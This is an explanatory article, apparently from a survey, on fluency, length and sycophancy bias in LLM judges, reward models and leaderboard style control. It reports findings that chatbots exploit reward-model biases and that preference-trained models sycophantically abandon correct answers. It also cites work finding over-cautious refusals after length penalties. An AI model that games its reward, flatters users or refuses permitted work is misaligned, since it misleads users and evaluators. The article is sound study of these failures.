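A judge that can't check an answer may be right to give some credit for polish. Suppose it has to choose between two answers, exactly one of which is correct, and that 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones are polished. If one answer is polished and the other plain, the odds that the polished one is correct are

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 2.33$$

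which is a probability of 70%. The log-odds are 0.85, close to the style weight of 0.81 calculated earlier for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages are invented, but they show that a weight of this size could come from sensible learning. As before, such a weight matters most on questions where the judge has little idea which answer is right.

Some evidence suggests that polish is informative about quality. In the study by Stureborg and colleagues, summaries that experts rated 5 for consistency had an average perplexity of 6.43, compared with 7.42 for those rated 2. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, answers in complex language had somewhat fewer factual errors than answers in simple language. RM-Bench deliberately removes this information by giving correct and wrong answers the same styles, so the habit of favoring polish, which helped judges during training, only causes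 mistakes there.

Inferring quality from polish is a reasonable explanation only when the judge can't check the content. Most judges in Soumik's experiment chose the Markdown version even though both answers made the same claims, and GPT-4o penalized hedging in correct answers even when it had a reference answer to check them against.

Even there, polish loses most of its value as a clue to correctness when someone selects answers for polish. With the same proportions, if 60% of all answers are correct, polished answers are right 68% of the time and plain ones 47%. Suppose a scorer then filters the answers, giving polish as much weight as correctness. It keeps 90% of the polished correct answers, 60% of the plain correct ones, 60% of the polished wrong ones and 20% of the plain wrong ones. Among the remaining answers, polished ones are right 76% of the time and plain ones 73%.

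The filter has improved the answers overall, but polish is now almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones. A plain answer has to be good to pass the filter, so most of the wrong answers that pass are polished. A second judge that gave polish as much weight as before would therefore overrate polished answers. If the filter were strong enough, plain answers would be more likely to be good than polished ones.

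Training can also break the link between style and accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, and the models acquired its style without its accuracy, so the style no longer distinguished an accurate model from an inaccurate one. Instructions about tone can break the link too. When language models hedge without being told to, their hedged answers are wrong more often than their other answers. But when Hosking and colleagues used instructions to set the tone, the cautious answers had the fewest errors. A judge that had learned to trust confidence from uninstructed answers would be misled by the instructed ones.

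### Judging two answers at once

Judges may also give style more weight when they compare two answers than when they assess each one separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparison makes a judge concentrate on superficial differences. The paper likens this to a job interview for an engineer, in which the interviewer may choose the candidate who speaks more fluently over the one with better technical skills, although assessing each separately would have revealed the difference in skill.

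The test of this idea used two sets of answer pairs. In the adversarial set of 319 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. The ordinary set has 1,131 human verdicts on answers from MT-Bench. Each judge either compared the two answers directly or scored them separately, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice. The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human ones.

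| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Direct comparison made every judge worse on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. The drop on adversarial pairs was smaller for better judges, and for GPT-4o it was about six pairs. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are unclear because the paper gives its accuracy in direct comparison as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another, and the second figure equals its accuracy with separate scores.

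The benefit on ordinary pairs may come from the scoring scale. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores for those pairs, which often produce ties, but used a finer scale for the adversarial pairs, based on the probability of each score. Ties are a problem for newer judges too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison almost always produced a preference and substantially improved the choice between two answers. Those pairs weren't designed to make the worse answer look attractive, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about style.

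Jeong and colleagues also examined 100 wrong verdicts in which the judge had first described each answer's strengths and weaknesses. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly identified what was wrong with the answer it then chose. However, some of the human verdicts are open to dispute. In the paper's example, which calls for a witty headline about spinach and intelligence, the judge picks "Spinach It To Win" over a headline about whether spinach is brain food or just another leafy green. Many readers would agree with the judge.

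Another test isolates the effect of the judge seeing both answers while it analyzes them. In a method called PREPAIR, the judge writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then compares the two using both analyses. In the control condition, it writes the same kind of analyses while seeing both answers.

| Judge | Direct comparison | Analyses written with both in view | Analyses written separately |
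|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

Writing an analysis made little difference for the two weaker judges unless they wrote it before seeing the other answer. This is good evidence that the format contributed to their mistakes. The order made no difference for GPT-4o, and the experiment included no judge newer than 2024.

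Scoring answers separately doesn't guarantee protection either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairwise judges were more biased by length and tone, but judges scoring one answer at a time were more easily fooled by text designed to trick them. Part of the evidence it cites for the greater bias of pairwise judges is the study by Jeong and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. In EMBER, hedging also hurt GPT-4o's verdicts on correct answers more when it saw them one at a time than when it compared pairs.

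Reward models are the clearest exception to the idea that side-by-side comparison makes judges favor fluent text. They score each answer alone, yet many of them give style a large weight. Comparison may still have influenced them through their training labels, which usually come from people who saw two answers side by side, often without time to check either one.

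## How is fluency bias linked to verbosity and sycophancy?

A rater who can't check an answer may reward it for being polished, being long, or agreeing with the user. Fluency bias, verbosity bias and sycophancy therefore tend to occur in the same reward models, and one answer can benefit from all three. They still need separate tests because they are different faults.

Polish and length are properties of the text. A reader can tell from the answer alone whether it has headings, sounds certain or runs to 400 words. Sycophancy is a relation between the answer and the user's opinion. "0.9 is greater than 0.11" agrees with a user who has just said so and contradicts one who has said the opposite, although not a word of it has changed. (Flattery such as "Great question!" is a borderline case, because it shows in the text whatever the user believes.)

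The minimal pairs for polish and length change the answer. To test for sycophancy, the experimenter can leave the answers alone and change what the user says. Suppose a judge gives these invented scores to the same two answers:

| What the user believes | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 8 | 4 |
| The wrong answer | 7 | 6 |

The correct answer's lead shrinks from 4 points to 1 when the user believes the wrong answer, though the judge still prefers the correct one. Polish can't explain the change, because both rows contain the same texts. Now suppose better prose adds 1.5 points to the wrong answer. It would still lose with the first user, 5.5 to 8, but it would win with the second, 7.5 to 7. Neither sycophancy nor fluency bias alone would have made the judge prefer the wrong answer here, but together they do.

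Researchers don't agree on how to measure sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main methods and note that current research doesn't examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Many of the measurements concern chatbots that write answers, not judges that score them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a claim inserted into the conversation moved a chatbot's answer and, separately, how firmly the chatbot had held that answer beforehand. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, at stages from the base model to the released chatbot. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative, most of the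 later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

### From long answers to agreeable ones

Researchers studied length first. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in training data, which teaches a reward model to treat length as a sign of quality. Chatbots trained with such a reward model learn to write longer answers, and the extra length can raise their benchmark scores.

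In the human data, people prefer longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would reproduce 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in another collection, PRISM, according to an estimate by Findeis and colleagues cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). People's preference for Markdown in Soumik's small test was about as weak. As with Markdown, a reward model that fitted the length preference exactly would give the longer answer a small lead whenever two answers were otherwise tied. Some of that lead may be deserved, because the longer answers in these collections may also contain more information. According to Zhao and colleagues, cited in the same paper, a reward model's scores rise with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then level off, as they might if the first hundred tokens carried most of the information.

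*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, October 2023) tested five AI assistants on four writing tasks and found sycophancy in all five. It then looked for a cause in existing human preference data and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Optimising answers against the reward models sometimes made the answers less truthful and more sycophantic.

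A convincingly written sycophantic answer has two advantages over a correct one, since it agrees with the user and argues well. If a judge prefers it, that is a preference reversal, but the choice alone doesn't show whether the agreement or the prose influenced the judge more. To find out, a researcher would have to show the judge the same answer with the user's opinion removed, and then a clumsy version of the answer with the opinion restored.

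Preference training probably isn't the only source of sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to imitate warmer conversation, without preference judgments, and that the models then affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often. Some of the versions that Yao and colleagues tested came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, so capitulation seems to appear before a reward model has any influence.

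### Subtracting one feature from a reward

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the chatbot may then exploit another feature the reward model favours, such as a confident tone. They call this reward bias substitution.

Their analysis starts with a measure of how much the reward depends on each feature. Let $\tilde{R}$ be the reward model's score, let $\phi_1$ be an answer's length, $\phi_2$ its expressed confidence and so on, and let $\Phi$ be the list of all these features. Over a fixed set of test answers, the dependence on each feature is

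$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde{R}]$$

These are the coefficients of an ordinary regression of the scores on the features. A projection then removes feature $i$:

$$\tilde{R}' = \tilde{R} - g_i\phi_i$$

If 100 extra tokens are associated with 2 extra points when the other features are held constant, the projection subtracts 2 points for every 100 tokens. On the same test answers, the length coefficient is then exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged, so the correction looks perfect.

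The chatbot, however, doesn't learn from the test answers. It learns from answers it writes itself during training, and the ideal result of that training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde{R}'(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gave answer $y$ to question $x$ before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to those original probabilities. The outcome therefore depends on how the chatbot answered before training. If its short answers are also its most confident, anything that favours short answers will favour confident ones too.

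### Four chatbots and one test score

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the fixed test answers can distinguish a successful repair from a substitution. Their proof uses three features that are uncorrelated in the test answers and can be thought of as length, confidence and accuracy. The reward model adds up all three with equal weight, though only accuracy has real value. The projection removes length from the reward, leaving confidence and accuracy.

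The table compares four chatbots that differ only in how the three features are correlated in their answers before training. Removing length changes a chatbot's average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and its average accuracy by $-\rho_{LA}/\beta$, where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LA}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with accuracy. The table gives these changes, in standard deviations, for $\beta = 1$. It reverses the sign of $\rho_{LC}$ used in the published proof, which holds for either sign, to represent a chatbot that hedges in its long answers.

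| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LA}$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the chatbot's longer answers were more accurate, so rewarding length had indirectly helped accuracy, and removing that reward did harm.

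The reward model, the projection and the test answers are identical in all four rows, so every benchmark score based on them is identical too. Adding test pairs, or even knowing the true quality of every test answer, wouldn't reveal the difference between the rows, because it lies in the chatbots. The theorem covers RM-Bench's scores but not the separate check on trained chatbots.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It assumes that each conversation has a single turn, that training reaches its mathematical optimum, and that rewards and features are bounded. It also assumes that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for real text, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, since a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks. The four chatbots also have normally distributed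 features and a linear reward, which make the solution easy to write down. Most importantly, the test answers must come from a different distribution than the chatbot's own. If they come from the chatbot itself, a researcher who knows $\beta$ can reweight them to estimate the result of training, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the chatbot rarely gave before.

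According to a companion theorem, researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring accuracy, along with every other irrelevant feature, in the chatbot's answers after training with the original reward and with the repaired one. This is almost true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by how those measurements change. In practice, the difficulty is listing the features, since a check on length, confidence and sycophancy can't detect a shift to a fourth feature.

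The definition of substitution is also broader than the word's usual meaning, because it covers changes in either direction. For example, if a length penalty made a chatbot less overconfident without changing its accuracy, that would count as a neutral substitution, even though most developers would welcome it.

Fixed tests have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they selected the best of several answers, and of 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

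### A length penalty on a small chatbot

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it towards those that scored above the group's average. The reward included a fixed penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R}'(x,y) = \tilde{R}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

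where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They used weights $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, and ran the training four times with each, from different random seeds.

TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the chatbot answers in its own words, tested factual accuracy. The chatbot was also asked to state the probability that each answer was right. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, checked general ability. Sycophancy was measured by how often the chatbot abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

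| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

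The AUROC row shows how well the chatbot's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With a penalty weight of 8, the chatbot wrote shorter answers, was wrong more often on TriviaQA, and stated its answers with slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty barely changed any of these measures, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. The changes in confidence and accuracy at a weight of 4 could be due to chance. Sycophancy didn't change significantly at either weight.

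The proposed explanation links verbosity to fluency bias through hedging. Hedges and caveats add length, so a length penalty discourages them. The reward model also discourages them. It is the Skywork model that did worse than chance in tests by Fein and colleagues when only the correct answer was hedged. Both parts of the reward therefore push the chatbot to sound sure.

The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation of it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so lost accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the growth in the gap between them. The confidence figures come from a separate trivia test, not from the answers that the reward model scored, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence.

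The length penalty was also severe. With a weight of 8, cutting 100 tokens raised the chatbot's score by 8 points, nearly as much as the better answer's average lead over the worse one when the same reward model scored JudgeBiasBench. A chatbot trained with such a large penalty might leave out useful content along with the hedges, which would be closer to overcorrection.

Refusals are another possibility. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count them and consider an increase unlikely, partly because they graded TriviaQA against known answers. But a refusal doesn't match the known answer, so it would lower the accuracy figure. They cite work by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of length penalty to three larger models and found that the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. That would also be a substitution, but toward too much caution instead of too much confidence.

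The experiment used one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts. A single LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the trivia answers. Training cut every answer off at 256 tokens, so the chatbot had little room to become verbose. With four runs per weight, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest weight runs from 29% to 52%. Results might differ with a larger chatbot, or with a milder penalty on a chatbot that was verbose.

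### A repair that passes its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published methods of reducing length bias on five reward models. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and had each reward model pick the best. One method, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts (a set of general requests), this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

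A reward model choosing the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average strength of the correlation between score and length rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation changed from +0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger one for short answers. After adjusting for length, that model's new choices won only 48.2% of comparisons against its original choices. The results for the other reward models ranged from 48.7% to 51.2%.

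The method by Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representations, did better. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and four of the five chose better answers. The two papers share several authors. This experiment shows that a bias can disappear from a pooled statistic and still affect the choice between answers to the same prompt. It doesn't show that other biases replaced the length bias, because nobody measured whether the selected answers had become more confident or more sycophantic.

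### Does agreement make answers longer?

A length penalty might reduce sycophancy if sycophantic answers tend to be long, and increase it if they tend to be short. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several Llama and Mistral models. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The analysis used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's actions.

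Endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter, or about twenty words, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). One plausible reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation and tact than telling them they were right. The pattern appeared in the raw averages of six of the eight models. Lamparth and colleagues had to infer from the data which value of the label meant endorsement, and the opposite reading would reverse the result.

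The models had also given a simple verdict on each post in a separate query. An answer's length was not reliably related to whether that verdict sided with the post's author. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on 72.1% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, which is only moderate agreement.

Other evidence links sycophancy to longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Beigi and colleagues in which tricks that exploited length bias and tricks that exploited sycophancy occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. A chatbot trained to exploit either bias also exploited the other more. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warm conversation, the more sycophantic models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. The direction of the link seems to depend on the task and on how length and sycophancy are measured, so a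 developer can't assume that correcting one will help with the other.

### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training and found none that reported enough to rule out a substitution. In five, the true quality of the answers fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the new tests with 64 answers per prompt. Another twelve measured the chatbot's own answers and reported an improvement, but didn't report changes in a stated list of other irrelevant features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in quality after training or selection.

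All twelve reported improvements could still be genuine, and some may have no side effects. The standard is also demanding, since a method passes only if every other irrelevant feature on the list stays unchanged. An improvement that came with slightly more bold text would count as contaminated, but a developer who cares mainly about correct answers might accept that side effect.

A more modest requirement would be to measure the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the chatbot's answers before and after the repair, preferably with two chatbots from different families. Lamparth and colleagues recommend something close to this. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the trained chatbot's answers, even though a length penalty is especially likely to change it.

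## Can the effect of style be subtracted from a leaderboard?

Leaderboard organisers can try to correct for style after collecting the votes, without retraining a judge or a chatbot. They estimate how much the length and formatting of a model's answers helped it win votes, then calculate how it would have ranked without that help.

### From votes to a ranking

To turn the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors into a ranking, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

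$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1 - P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \beta_i - \beta_j$$

If A is 0.5 stronger than B, it should win 62% of their contests. If B is also 0.5 stronger than C, then A is 1.0 stronger than C and should beat it 73% of the time. A computer looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The site originally used Elo ratings, which change after each vote, but switched in December 2023 because the new method gave more stable ratings, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). (LMSYS is the research group that ran the site.)

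Style enters the formula as an extra term:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1 - P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s$$

Each $z_s$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. The coefficient $\gamma_s$ is the change in the log-odds of winning per unit of that difference. A single regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

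Suppose a model wins 64% of its votes against a rival, which is a log-odds of 0.575, and its extra formatting is worth 0.40. Its advantage in strength is then 0.175, so its adjusted win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.175}} \approx 0.54$$

Most of its lead came from formatting. On the Elo scale, 0.40 is about 70 points.

### Correcting an LLM judge for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression has a term for the model, one for the difficulty of the instruction, and one for length:

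$$\phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}(\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b)}\right)$$

Here $\text{len}_m$ and $\text{len}_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, sd is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is a separate coefficient for each model. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. Setting this term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

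The correction changed the leaderboard of March 2024 a good deal.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
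| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues think these models may have exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

They also tested whether a developer could still raise a score by asking for longer answers. Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With the correction, its win rates ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction did less for some other models. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers from 13.8 points to 12.2, although the gap shrank by about 40% in log-odds. Some of the remaining gap may reflect useful detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions (2024)* found that length instructions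 could still move a Llama-3-8B model's corrected score from 23% to 29%.

Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut an answer to a few characters wherever the model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The cut answers won 3.7% of comparisons, but the corrected win rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

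The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). Arena's own ranking did not adjust for style at the time, so the increase is evidence that the corrected judge agrees better with voters, but not that it is better at recognising correct answers.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) applied the same idea to human votes. Its regression covered length, headers, lists and bold text. It divided the difference between the two answers on each feature by their total, so the gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the gap between 500 and 520. The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Models can share a rank.

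| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, no correction | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of votes, which is a mild preference. The weak effect of Markdown fits the human choices in Soumik's small test.

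The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for its web search leaderboard in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in chat. This implies that style control was already the default for chat. Style control was still in use in mid-2026, when andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a Gemini model was missing from the published table of style-controlled scores, and a member of Arena's staff added it.

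Arena now treats other biases the same way. In May 2026 it began counting votes from chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes corrections for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

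The different result for web search suggests that using one coefficient for every kind of question is a weakness. For example, GPT-4o's opposite preferences for factual questions and creative writing nearly cancel out, so a single coefficient would miss them.

### When longer answers are better

Style control can remove real quality along with style. The strengths already account for how good each model is on average, so the length coefficient comes mostly from differences between votes on the same two models. It is positive if A beats B more often on questions where A's answer is unusually long. But A's answer may be long because it includes the working for a maths problem, and voters may choose it for the working. The regression then counts the value of the working as an effect of length and subtracts it from every model that shows its working. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives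 step-by-step explanations as an example.

In the invented example above, suppose that 0.25 of the 0.40 came from useful content and only 0.15 from formatting. Subtracting only the 0.15 would leave a log-odds of 0.425 and a win rate of 60%, so an adjusted rate of 54% understates the model's quality. The adjustment can also be too small. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, long answers will lose votes for being wrong, and the regression will underestimate the appeal of length.

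A feature's coefficient can include the effect of another feature left out of the regression. The published coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left out length and 0.031 when it included length, so most of the apparent effect of lists was an effect of length. Controlling for quality might reduce the length coefficient in the same way, but the regression has no measure of quality apart from the votes. LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and Markdown to find out. In such a trial, voters could see the same content in different forms, as in a minimal pair.

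### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and publicised a high Arena score, but the score belonged to a different, experimental version tuned for conversation. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

Later that month, Arena's *sentiment control* added terms for emojis and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each chatbot's answers, from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

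The experimental model's fall suggests that a cheerful tone had helped it, though cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways. It also shows that style control covers only the features someone has thought to include. Length and Markdown had been in the regression since 2024, but a developer could still gain votes with emojis and enthusiasm, much as a chatbot trained with a length penalty may shift to another feature that the reward model scores highly. Arena describes no term that measures confident wording, although people tend to overrate assertive answers.

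A style term could not have fixed the mismatch between the tested model and the released one, which Arena's rules address separately. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that the version it submits before release is identical to the one it will publish, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. Subtracting style also doesn't correct for a related practice, criticised in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), in which companies tested models privately and reported only some of the scores.

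### What do LLM-judged benchmarks measure?

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark that replaces Arena's voters with an LLM judge. They asked four judges from 2023 and 2024 to rate answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Across the ranked models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the score for style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

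They then altered the answers of the top-scoring model, a version of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers blander lowered it by 8%, making them as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

These results show that the judge was lenient about factual errors, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence, while the factual change may have left most of an answer correct. Very short answers may also have lost useful detail, despite instructions to keep every factual claim.

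The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that bases every score on one general impression would produce a high correlation for style even without giving style special weight. A follow-up study, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), found that the ratings for most criteria had correlations above 0.93 with one another, so the judges hardly distinguished between those criteria.

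Training experiments give better evidence that a high score from a judge doesn't imply more knowledge. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues further trained three small chatbots on preference data using direct preference optimisation. They then evaluated the chatbots on Arena-Hard-Auto and 19 existing tests with known answers.

| Chatbot's original training data | LLM judge's score | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
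|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 to 12.4 | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 to 40.8 | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 to 13.8 | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 |

The judge's score rose by half or more each time, while knowledge fell slightly. The Magpie chatbot became safer, so style may not account for all of its higher score.

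Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's, two benchmarks with known answers. With eight models, however, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

### Single verdicts stay wrong

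A ranking can look reliable even when the individual verdicts behind it are not. In the follow-up study, the five criteria did not explain 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's individual verdicts, or about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Once the verdicts were converted to Elo-style scores, the criteria explained almost all of the variation. Averaging over many votes hid the noise, along with any disagreement between the verdicts and the judges' own ratings.

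Style control works on averages across many comparisons. If a judge picks a polished false answer over a plain true one, the regression may lower the polished model's estimated strength, but the verdict is still wrong. Adjusting the averages is enough for someone who only wants to know which model is better, but it doesn't help someone who uses the judge to choose between two particular answers.

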